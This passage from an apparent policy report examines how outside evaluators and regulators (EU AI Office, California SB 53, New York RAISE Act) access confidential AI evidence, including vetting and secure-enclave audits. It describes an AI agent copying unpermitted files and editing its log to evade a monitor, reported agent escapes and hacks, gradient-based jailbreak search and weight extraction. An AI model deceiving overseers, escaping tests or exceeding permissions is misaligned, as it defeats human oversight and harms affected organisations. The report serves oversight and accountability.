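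A clearance would also make it harder for a developer to exclude a critic as a confidentiality risk, because the government would already have found that person trustworthy. But the government would gain a similar power to exclude critics, and might delay the clearance of an evaluator who had embarrassed a minister.

A security clearance can cover more than one project. The Performance Accountability Council reports that the US Department of War takes up to two days to accept someone the government has already vetted. An evaluator who waited eight months for her first assignment could therefore start the next one within a week, if she had a sponsor and the developer agreed.

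The government could also tell cleared evaluators which attacks to expect. For example, if an intelligence agency knew that a hostile state was trying to steal model weights through cloud providers, it could ask an evaluator to check that route first. The evaluator could do so without telling the public why.

### What a clearance would not solve

The threat of prison for leaking state secrets would not protect most of what a developer wants to keep confidential. The American government can normally classify only information that it owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. A private company's training method or filter threshold doesn't usually qualify. A cleared evaluator who leaked such a detail could be sued for breach of contract and perhaps prosecuted for stealing trade secrets, much as an uncleared one could. She would probably also lose her clearance, which would matter a great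 deal if her career depended on it.

If the government tried to close this gap by taking control of the evidence and classifying it, it would create a worse problem. The developer's own engineers would need clearances to read the evidence, and many are foreign nationals who could not get them, so the company might be unable to fix a fault that its reviewers had found.

Nationality would also limit the supply of reviewers. American clearances generally go only to citizens, and HCSEC hired only British nationals, whereas AI research is unusually international. If an evaluation team of 12 had five foreign nationals, one citizen who refused to fill in the questionnaire and another who failed the vetting, only five people could do the work. Vetting would make the team safer with secrets, but it would also make the team worse at finding faults if the seven people excluded included the one who best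 understood the developer's monitoring system.

Transluce's assessment of OpenAI lasts six weeks, so an evaluator who applied for a Top Secret clearance on the first day would typically get it about six months after the work had ended. Governments could avoid this delay by sponsoring clearances for a pool of evaluators before any developer needed them. Some of the vetting they paid for would go unused, but that cost seems reasonable.

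Vetting can also miss people who become a risk later. UK Security Vetting calls vetting a snapshot and expects managers to keep watching for changes. The United States now uses automated record checks between investigations, but these are more likely to detect an arrest or a bankruptcy than an undisclosed job offer from a rival developer.

The most serious drawback of security clearance is that it restricts what reviewers can publish. A reviewer who has read classified material must be careful not to reveal it, even by accident, and the officials who check her draft have little reason to take risks. If they remove a paragraph that embarrasses the government's favourite supplier, she may be unable to say what it contained. The Huawei reports show that cleared reviewers can support blunt public criticism. But a government-chaired oversight board wrote those reports, and an inspector who thought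 them too mild could not freely publish her own.

### Vetting without classification

A government could vet evaluators without classifying the developer's evidence. HCSEC worked partly this way, with vetted staff inspecting Huawei's source code, which was company property, in a secure building. But the staff also signed the Official Secrets Act, the British law against leaking state secrets. An AI evaluator would need to do so only if she also saw government material.

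Governments already vet large numbers of people who never handle state secrets. Britain's vetting service processed just over 100,000 checks on aviation workers in the first nine months of a scheme that began in 2022. The United States vets people for "public trust" positions, whose holders could do damage even without access to classified information, and aims to complete these checks in 25 days. A similar check could work for AI evaluators.

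1. A recognised evaluation organisation, rather than the developer, nominates its researchers.
2. The government vets them and returns a yes or a no, with a right of appeal, and keeps the personal details to itself.
3. Developers agree in advance to accept a yes as settling any question about the person's background, though they can still object to a specific conflict of interest.
4. A contract protects the company's secrets and sets out what the evaluator may publish, and the government has no right to edit her report.

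Foreign nationals could take part, although the government may find it hard to check someone who has recently arrived from a country that won't share its records. Such a researcher could begin with less dangerous evidence. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the data they need, for a limited time, which would reduce the harm any one person could do. While a decision is pending, the researcher could be escorted, as at HCSEC, or start work after a preliminary check, as in the United States, where about 80% of applicants can do so, according to the council's incomplete data.

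Reviewers would then need full clearances only for evidence that includes real state secrets, such as tests of nuclear knowledge. A team of ten might have two cleared members who examine those tests and tell the other eight whether the tests were adequate. The eight could not check that judgement, so the two should come from different organisations and write their conclusions separately before comparing them.

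The government could have 30 days to object to the parts it does have to check before publication, and the report would mark every place where officials removed something. Reports should also come out on a fixed date each year, whether or not the findings are welcome. Readers would then notice a missing report at once, instead of learning about it from a newspaper two years later, as they did with Huawei.

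## Confidential disclosure to regulators in the EU, California and New York

Most outside reviewers of AI developers see confidential evidence only because the developer agrees to show it, but regulators can demand some of it by law. Developers of the most capable models must already report to the European Commission and California, and from 1 January 2027 they must also report to New York.

### Model Reports under the EU's Code of Practice

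The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their most capable general-purpose models, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice or in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer gives the AI Office a Model Report, a kind of risk report, by the time it puts a model on the market. The only redactions allowed are those that national security law requires. Among other things, the report contains:

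- the results of every relevant test, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each
- the model's safeguards and their limitations
- the security measures that protect the model
- reports by outside evaluators, where confidentiality agreements allow
- a high-level account of how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months

Five samples are too few to reliably reveal an occasional problem. If a model misbehaves in one transcript out of 20, five random transcripts will show no misbehavior 77% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more transcripts, and it will often need to.

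A developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter one without delay and the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith. The office might therefore read the test results three weeks after the public starts using the model. For its most capable models, the developer must usually send an update at least every six months. It must also keep detailed descriptions of the model's design, tests and safeguards for ten years, in case the office asks for them.

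The public gets much less information than regulators do. Developers publish a summary only when it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, find that the Act itself also directs sensitive information to narrower audiences in confidence.

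### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information from developers and evaluate their models itself. Before it asks for access to a model, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

A further regulation, which took effect on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets out how these evaluations work. When the European Commission orders a developer to provide access, it must specify the technical means, the components and the time limit. It can also set a minimum connection speed, which could have helped the newspapers that searched OpenAI's training data.

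The law firm CMS noted that the draft regulation allowed the Commission to demand source code, model weights and access to the computers that host the model. The draft also let the Commission make developers switch off logging, which would stop them from watching the tests. The Future of Life Institute (2026) discussed this provision in its comments. The final version of that paragraph doesn't mention logging, though the Commission could presumably still make switching it off a condition of access.

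The European Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of its scientific panel, to carry out an evaluation. Panel members must be independent of every AI provider, and the Commission pays them for work the AI Office requests. This allows outside evaluators to gain access without a developer's invitation. However, the independence requirement may exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, since those whose employers take developers' fees, as Accenture does, might not count as independent.

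Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, experts and officials have the same duty of confidentiality. The rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, except in certain cases listed in the EU's trade secrets directive, such as revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. Authorities must also request only the data they strictly need, secure it, and delete it once they no longer need it.

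### California's SB 53

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The reporting rules don't cover a model trained with less computing, even if it is very capable.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these companies to send the state Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a kind the law specifies. The summaries are due every three months unless the company chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing.

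An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish their assessments of internal use. Lawmakers replaced this requirement with confidential summaries and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the amendments.

The office therefore receives far less than the AI Office does. It gets a summary without the underlying tests and may learn nothing about a danger the developer never assessed. The law also doesn't give it the power to evaluate a model, as the Commission can.

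Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only staff with a specific need to know may see reports about internal use. The summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law.

Different rules cover documents that developers must publish, such as safety frameworks and the report that accompanies each new model. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

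METR corrected two of the reasons Anthropic gave for redactions in its report on Claude Opus 4.6, but under SB 53 nobody routinely checks such reasons against the full text. The attorney general could presumably obtain the full text in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect a bad redaction.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Much of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), including the definitions, redaction rules and quarterly summaries, follows California's wording.

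The main differences make New York's version stricter:

- Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.
- A developer that wants to send its summaries on a different schedule needs the regulator's agreement.
- The maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation.
- The regulator can consider further reporting rules, such as making developers send it their safety frameworks.

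New York's regulator is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Large developers will share the office's running costs, so its budget may depend less on the legislature than most regulators' budgets do.

The final text of New York's law appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts reports on internal use from the state's public-records law if developers submit them under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. California's equivalent reference is correct, so New York's drafters probably copied California's structure and then moved the duty. A court would likely read the exemption as the legislature intended. Until a court does so or the legislature corrects the text, a developer's lawyers have a reason to keep the summaries vague.

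### One missed deception under three sets of rules

Suppose in February 2027 a developer's engineers discover that an internal AI agent has spent two weeks copying files it had no permission to read. The agent edited its own activity log, so the monitor did not detect the copying. Nobody was hurt, and the agent did not reach any model weights or outside systems. The agent runs on a model the company already sells.

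| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer report it? | Yes, if it is a serious cybersecurity breach. If not, only if it undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable | Yes, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If not, only as part of a risk assessment that the developer summarises | As in California |
| To whom? | The AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | The Office of Emergency Services | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
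| How fast? | Five days for a breach. An updated Model Report has no fixed deadline | 15 days, or in the next summary | 72 hours, or in the next summary |
| Who else may see it? | Experts the Commission appoints | For an incident report: the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies | For either kind of report: other government bodies, including the attorney general |

If the engineers make the discovery at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February and immediately recognise it as an incident, the developer must report it to New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday, to the AI Office by Saturday if it is a serious breach, and to California by 16 February. New York's 72 hours start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a long internal investigation would not extend the deadline.

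The developer is the first to judge whether any of these deadlines apply. In the EU, it might decide that the episode was only a "near miss", meaning that a serious incident could have happened but did not. It would then have to update its Model Report if the episode had materially undermined the argument that the model's risks were acceptable. The European Commission's Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" to complete the update and another five business days to deliver it. If the developer had not yet released the model or a similar one, there would be no Model Report to update.

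In both states, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The kind that fits this example is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Editing the log was deceptive, but the company could argue that copying some files did not make a catastrophe any more likely, and leave the episode out of its incident reports.

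Under these laws, the agent's deception matters more than the monitor's failure. If the agent had hidden nothing and the monitor had missed the copying because it read only one record in a thousand, neither state would require an incident report. Anthropic's unlogged agents, which skipped permission checks and deleted other people's jobs, probably fall outside the definition, since nothing published suggests that they deceived anyone.

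California's law might not require OpenAI to report even its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The law covers a cyberattack by an unsupervised model if it causes harm on the scale of a catastrophe, and this one apparently did not. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had also deceived the company in the way the law describes. The EU's Code covers serious cyberattacks that cause less harm.

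An employee who thinks her company has misjudged such a case can report it to the government. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they have reasonable cause to report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection before passing the bill, though a contractor might be the person who reads the monitor's alerts.

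The quarterly summaries can also arrive too late to influence how a company uses a model. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A model could be in internal use for that long between two summaries. Maheshwari and colleagues propose that developers write a risk report, in a format that suits all three sets of rules, whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

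### Regulators as targets for theft

A regulator holds several companies' secrets in one place. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 developers. If all of those developers filed Model Reports, one break-in at the AI Office could reveal the weaknesses of every leading model sold in Europe, along with each company's plans for the next six months. California's summaries would be less useful to a thief because they contain less.

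Intruders have already gained access to confidential company information held by an American regulator. In February 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, found that intruders had used an administrator's account to read its staff's email. Bloomberg reported that they had had access to about 150,000 messages from around 100 accounts since the middle of 2023. The OCC told Congress in April 2025 that the emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition that its staff used in examinations. JPMorgan Chase and BNY then shared less information with the OCC electronically, according to Bloomberg.

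Officials had discussed the banks in ordinary email, so the intruders didn't need to break into a secure filing system. An AI regulator could make the same mistake. Even if it stored a Model Report in an encrypted system, an official might email a colleague that one developer's filter misses requests in a certain language, and few of the system's safeguards would protect that email.

In the other case, an intruder got into the filing system itself. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks, ran an online tool through which chemical plants submitted security information. The intruder had access to the system from 23 to 26 January 2024 through a flaw in an Ivanti remote-access product. The intruder may have seen lists of dangerous chemicals at particular sites, assessments of the sites' vulnerabilities, their security plans, and personal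 details of people the government had checked for links to terrorism.

CISA had encrypted the data and found no evidence that the intruder had taken any, but it could not rule out access. It warned the companies and individuals in June, about five months later. An AI developer would want to know much sooner, since it could change a filter threshold in a day if it knew someone might have read it.

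The chemical-security programme's legal authority had expired in July 2023, six months before the break-in, so the system held records from a programme that could no longer operate. This strongly supports the EU's rule that authorities must delete data they no longer need. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets a date for deleting a developer's reports.

Filing with several regulators increases the risk of an intrusion. If each of three regulators had a 3% chance of a serious intrusion in any year, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one intrusion in five years would be about 37%. The 3% is only an assumption, but two federal agencies, one of them specialising in cybersecurity, suffered such intrusions within a few years of each other.

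The AI Office could reduce the damage by holding less confidential material. The Code requires developers to provide "access" to the Model Report through a secure channel that the office chooses, but this may not require a permanent copy. Officials could read the descriptions of unfixed weaknesses in a reading room and keep only their conclusions. An independent host could hold a sealed copy in case the developer later disputed what the text had said.

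The ordinary parts of these filings are less of a concern. Test methods, staff responsibilities and most risk assessments would give an attacker little help, and some developers already publish them. The OCC intrusion therefore does not justify a developer withholding everything. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) similarly warns that companies can obstruct the AI Act's transparency rules by claiming that basic features of a system are trade secrets.

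### What the public can learn about the regulators

Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers, because many important details are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret. A regulator can receive those details without publishing them, and it has powers that METR lacks. It can also compare filings from different developers. If three developers each reported that their monitors missed the work of sub-agents, the AI Office could recognise a common fault that none of them knew the others had.

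But the public can't tell whether the regulator did any of this. An official who read a Model Report closely and found it convincing looks the same from outside as one who never opened it. A report could realistically go unread, because a regulator may have too few people who can understand a frontier model. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who had led its drafting said the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 staff. Their statement, which appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, praised the unit's existing employees but said there were few of them and that urgent deadlines took up their time.

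California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, starting in 2027, and New York's regulator must do the same from 2028. The fixed dates make these reports harder to shelve than those of Britain's Huawei oversight board. But the incident information must be anonymized and aggregated, and California's report need not cover the quarterly summaries. A count of two incidents could mean that AI companies had a safe year or that they interpreted the definition of an incident narrowly.

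Regulators could publish more about their own work without exposing a developer's secrets. They could report how many filings they received, how many they read in full, how often they asked for more evidence, and how many times a developer changed something as a result. A legislature could also give an inspector access to the filings to check a random sample of the regulator's decisions.

Confidential filing is better than no disclosure, particularly for weaknesses that nobody should publish, but it is a poor substitute for publishing everything else. California's lawmakers hid the harmless parts of internal-use assessments along with the dangerous ones when they moved the assessments from public documents to confidential summaries.

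### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office's new powers are facing their first test, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). After OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations, the Commission asked both companies in October for more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected anyone in the EU.

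On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. They had not begun by 6 December, when Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quoted a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales if it finds a violation.

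The Commission may not have authority in this case, because the AI Act exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption applies, the Commission's power would be weakest during research, when developers know least about what a new model will do.

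The companies' replies are confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether they were complete or whether the Commission is right to pursue the matter. A formal decision would probably reveal much more. The Commission's published decision against Altice described the company's secret exchanges with PT Portugal meeting by meeting, but it was dated three years after those exchanges.

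## Access to model weights inside secure enclaves

The European Commission's draft rules for evaluating AI models allowed it to demand a model's weights, the most dangerous evidence a developer holds. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot inspect, could let a reviewer run tests on the weights without getting a copy. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers and companies tried this, first with stand-ins for the secrets and then with a real proprietary model.

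### Why a reviewer might need the weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argued for white-box review in January 2024, when outside evaluators of closed models mostly sent prompts and read the answers. Such tests can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. The paper describes several kinds of test that need calculations on the weights.

One test that requires access to the weights is a gradient-based search for harmful prompts. A gradient shows how a small change to the input would change the output, so a program can use it to find a prompt that makes the model misbehave. These prompts often look like gibberish that no human tester would think to type. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running this search on an openly available model and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones.

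An evaluator can also study the model's internal activity. If she suspects that a model panders to users' politics, she can train a simple classifier to predict from that activity whether a user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model is probably not adapting its answers to users' politics. This is better evidence than a collection of even-handed answers, which might only mean that she asked the wrong questions.

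The paper acknowledges that interpretability methods are imperfect and that some black-box attacks on language models work about as well as white-box ones. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that black-box tests are easy to repeat and show how a system would behave in practice, whereas internal measurements have to be interpreted. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model by January 2026, so the benefit for closed frontier models, though plausible, is largely undemonstrated.

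A developer could run an evaluator's white-box tests on the developer's own servers, but it could then see the tests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outsiders can't fully trust an evaluation if the evaluator has no privacy. Test questions can also end up in training data by accident, which inflates later scores. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models that other researchers examined.

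### How an enclave works

The owner of an ordinary computer can read whatever is in its memory. An enclave's processor prevents this by encrypting the enclave's memory with a key that it creates at start-up and destroys at shutdown. The cloud company that runs the machine never has the key.

Encryption hides the data but doesn't show what the software inside will do with it. Remote attestation deals with this. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key, and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signatures. Before sending anything secret, a reviewer sends the enclave a fresh random number, called a nonce. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the chip's reply as

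signature = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

The hash is a short fingerprint of the software, and it would change if even one character of the code changed. The nonce shows that the reply is new and not a recording from an earlier, legitimate session.

A fingerprint is only useful if the reviewer knows which program it belongs to. If the source code is public and always compiles to an identical file, she can build the program herself and compare fingerprints. Huawei's inspectors spent years trying to get such a match. The reviewer must also check that the program has no remote login and can send out only the agreed result.

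Either side may want to hide some of its own code too. Trask and colleagues propose restricting the hidden parts to functions from an approved list. The list might include multiplying two tables of numbers, but not opening a network connection.

Purely cryptographic methods can compute on secret data without requiring trust in a chip manufacturer, but they are far too slow for large models. Duddu and He cite reported times of hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of a word).

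### A test with 400 secret questions

Suppose an evaluator has written 400 questions to test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The developer must not see the questions, because it could train the model to refuse exactly those 400. The evaluator must not copy the weights. The test could run as follows, using the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe.

1. The two sides agree on what will come out: the model's answers for the evaluator, and the number of dangerous answers for both.
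2. One side rents an enclave and starts it. This side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side requests an attestation and checks the fingerprint.
4. The evaluator sends her questions and test code through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave.
5. The developer sends the weights and the code that runs the model in the same way.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, apart from the hidden parts, and approves it. The enclave runs nothing until both have done so.
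7. The enclave puts the questions to the model, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

The evaluator marks the answers and reports that 37 of the 400 were dangerous. The developer couldn't have prepared for the questions, so the result is more convincing than one from an ordinary test.

However, the developer doesn't know which 37 answers were dangerous, so it can't check the marking and will find the fault harder to fix. The evaluator could show the developer ten of the failures and then replace those questions. If they disagreed about the marking, a third party they both trust could read the rest.

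### Trials from 2024 to 2026

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran an early trial in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. GPT-2, an old and openly available model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on and running the test took 28 minutes 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the model took 1 minute 11 seconds of that time.

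In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclave had no GPU, the chip that normally runs large models, and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an ordinary GPU. It also cost about 48 times as much per token. Most of the difference in speed came from the missing GPU, since ordinary processors without an enclave were only about 10% faster than the enclave. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one, although the set-ups differed in other ways.

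Newer enclaves include GPUs and are much faster. In June 2026 the think tank Pour Demain and the enclave company Tinfoil reported running GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs. They attached a tool that copies out the model's internal activity, which is one form of white-box access. With the tool attached, the enclave slowed the model by about a third. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) explain in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that a GPU can normally replay a recorded sequence of instructions for each token, but the tool prevents this, so the computer has to send hundreds of separate instructions through an encrypted link. The tool itself slowed the model more than the enclave did, making it about 3.5 times slower in one set of timings even without an enclave.

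*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the slowdown for more ordinary work on newer chips. It did not test whether the enclaves were secure. Both sets of measurements come from companies in the enclave business.

| Work inside the enclave | Slowdown | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model, with well-configured software | 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
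| Running a model, with poorly configured software | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training a model | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Running GLM-5.1 while recording its internal activity | About 33% | McCann-Sayles and Verma |

These costs are small enough that speed is no longer a good reason to refuse an enclave for a model of this size.

In August 2026, Google announced the first trial with real secrets on both sides, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The trial tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, in an enclave on Google's own cloud. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, ran the test with prompts on dangerous subjects from the unreleased part of an MLCommons benchmark. No model had processed these prompts before. AVERI's staff then decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute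 ran a second test with its own secret prompts.

The participants' paper gives no scores, so the trial showed that the arrangement works but not how safe the model is. The trial also involved two compromises. First, Google could not easily rebuild the model's software from public components, so nobody could check all of its code against an approved list, which AVERI knew and accepted. Second, Google's own service signed and verified the attestation.

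The second compromise seems more serious. An enclave is meant to stay secure unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together against the user. Here Google was both the cloud company and the developer from which AVERI wanted to hide the prompts. Google would risk its cloud business by cheating, which is some protection, but a trial on another company's cloud would be more convincing.

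AVERI also saw only the model's answers, so this was a black-box test with secret questions. Pour Demain used a white-box method, but on a model whose weights anyone can download. None of these trials ran white-box tests on a closed model, as a reviewer who needs the weights would want to do.

### Physical attacks on the hardware

Enclaves are weakest against attackers with physical access to the machine. Researchers published new attacks on enclave hardware in 2025. Schnabl and colleagues cite one that uses memory aliasing, in which the attacker makes two addresses refer to the same piece of memory to bypass the processor's protections. If an attack reveals a chip's signing key, the attacker can forge attestations that make an ordinary computer look like an enclave, and a reviewer might send her questions to it.

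Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, also warn that the H100 and H200, the GPUs used in Google's and Pour Demain's trials, do not keep their own memory confidential the way processors do. *AViD Workshop 2026* recommends enclosures that prevent physical tampering or at least record it.

A machine in the developer's building therefore protects the weights better than the test questions, and a machine in the evaluator's office does the reverse. The developer's building is usually the better choice, because stolen weights could do far more harm than stolen questions and the evaluator can write new questions. Sealing the machine in an enclosure that both sides inspect would give the questions some protection there.

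Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, suggest splitting a secret among several providers of enclaves, so that *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. They assume that each provider's breach has a chance *p* of detection, that detection costs each colluder a penalty *C*, and that the colluders share the proceeds equally. Stealing a secret worth *V* then does not pay if

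*V* ≤ *kC* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a 30% chance of detection and a $100 million penalty, one provider can safely hold a secret worth up to about $43 million, while three can hold one worth about $575 million. A frontier model's weights may well be worth more than that. The calculation also holds only if thieves care about the penalty, which a foreign intelligence service might not.

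### Leaks through permitted results

Even an enclave with perfect hardware would release whatever the two sides had agreed to release, and either side could try to hide stolen data in it. For example, a model with 744 billion parameters, at one byte each, has 744 gigabytes of weights. An evaluator who could hide one megabyte in each set of results would need 744,000 runs to copy all the weights. But 400 of the evaluator's test questions, at 60 words each, would fit into that megabyte several times over, so hidden code in the developer's software could steal the questions much more easily than the evaluator could steal the weights this way.

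White-box results are more dangerous because they can be used to calculate the weights. Many layers of a model multiply an input *x* by a table of weights *W* to produce *y* = *Wx*, so someone who records *x* and *y* for enough different inputs can solve for *W*. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* gives a similar warning, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says it is unclear how well enclaves would resist auditors who tried to extract weights.

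The two sides can reduce this risk by releasing conclusions instead of raw measurements. In the test for political pandering, the evaluator needs only the classifier's accuracy. The enclave could calculate this and delete the recorded activity.

### Approval before every experiment

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes OpenMined's basic procedure, in which a researcher proposes a question, the model's owner approves it, and the researcher receives only the answer. This procedure suits a fixed test much better than an investigation. An evaluator who notices something odd in a model's internal activity needs to run a different experiment, which she can't write until she has seen the first result. If she ran 40 experiments and each took as long to approve as the one in OpenMined's 2024 trial, the approvals alone would take about 18 hours of joint meetings.

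A reviewer can prepare some of the work on a mock model with the same interface as the real one. This helps her find mistakes in her code, but the mock won't have the hidden behaviour she is looking for. The developer can also infer what she suspects from a refused request or from the order of her requests.

Approving a set of tools in advance would be more practical. Pour Demain's proposed design lets an evaluator record and alter a model's internal activity, see which parts of the model handle an input, and calculate gradients. With a daily limit on how much data leaves the enclave, the evaluator could use these tools in any order without asking for approval again. An evaluator working on a company machine, as in OpenAI's pilot, will probably still learn more when the question is open-ended.

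### Whether the tested weights are the ones in use

Attestation can show which model an enclave loaded, but it doesn't show that the developer's customers or staff use the same one. To address this, Schnabl and colleagues propose that the enclave publish a signed record after a test, containing the score and the fingerprints of the model and the test. The developer would also serve its customers from enclaves, which would load only a model whose fingerprint matches the record. Each answer would come with proof that the tested model produced it. With well-configured software, this might slow the service by only a few percent, though *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current enclaves as unsuitable for running the largest frontier models at scale.

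Their design also allows a developer to test a compressed model and sell the full one, with proof that the compressed model came from the full one. That proof does not establish that the two behave alike. A reviewer should insist on testing the full model when a small difference could matter, for example in how often it refuses dangerous requests.

The signed record, like any fingerprint of the weights, would miss faults in the filters and settings around the model unless it covered those too. It also cannot reveal a model that the company secretly runs outside the enclaves.

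### AI reviewers that read and are erased

An enclave could hold an AI reviewer as well as the evidence. Stephenson and colleagues developed this idea for inventors, who must describe an invention to sell it but risk the buyer stealing it. In their proposal, two AI agents negotiate inside an enclave, where the seller's agent reveals the invention in full. If they reach a deal, the buyer receives the invention and the seller is paid. If not, the enclave deletes everything, including what the buyer's agent learned.

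Shumailov and colleagues at Google generalise this to an AI model that acts as a trusted third party. The people involved agree on the model, its instructions, and what may go in and come out. The model keeps no memory between tasks.

For a safety review, a developer could load its unredacted risk report and a year of monitoring records into the enclave. The agreed question might be whether these documents reveal any way that staff use the company's models without being monitored, and the only permitted answers would be "yes", "no" and "cannot tell". The enclave would publish the answer and erase everything else. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for judging confidential grant applications, with signed proof of which model, marking scheme and instructions produced each verdict.

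An AI reviewer could read far more records than a human team. It would need no cooling-off period before reviewing a rival, because it would remember nothing. Restricting its output to one of three one-word verdicts would also leave little room for leaks. Duddu and He found that a model in an enclave can still leak secrets through what it writes, so they trained theirs to resist this and added a monitor that rewrites revealing passages.

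The chief objection is that nothing guarantees the verdict is right. Cryptographic methods come with mathematical proofs, but Shumailov and colleagues concede that the guarantees of their own approach are "more heuristic and thus weaker", because they depend on the model's competence and trustworthiness. Attestation makes this worse by favouring open models, which everyone can inspect, because a developer can download the model and test versions of a report on it before submitting one. If the model wrongly accepts 2% of misleading versions, a developer that tries 100 independent versions has about an 87% chance of finding one that passes.

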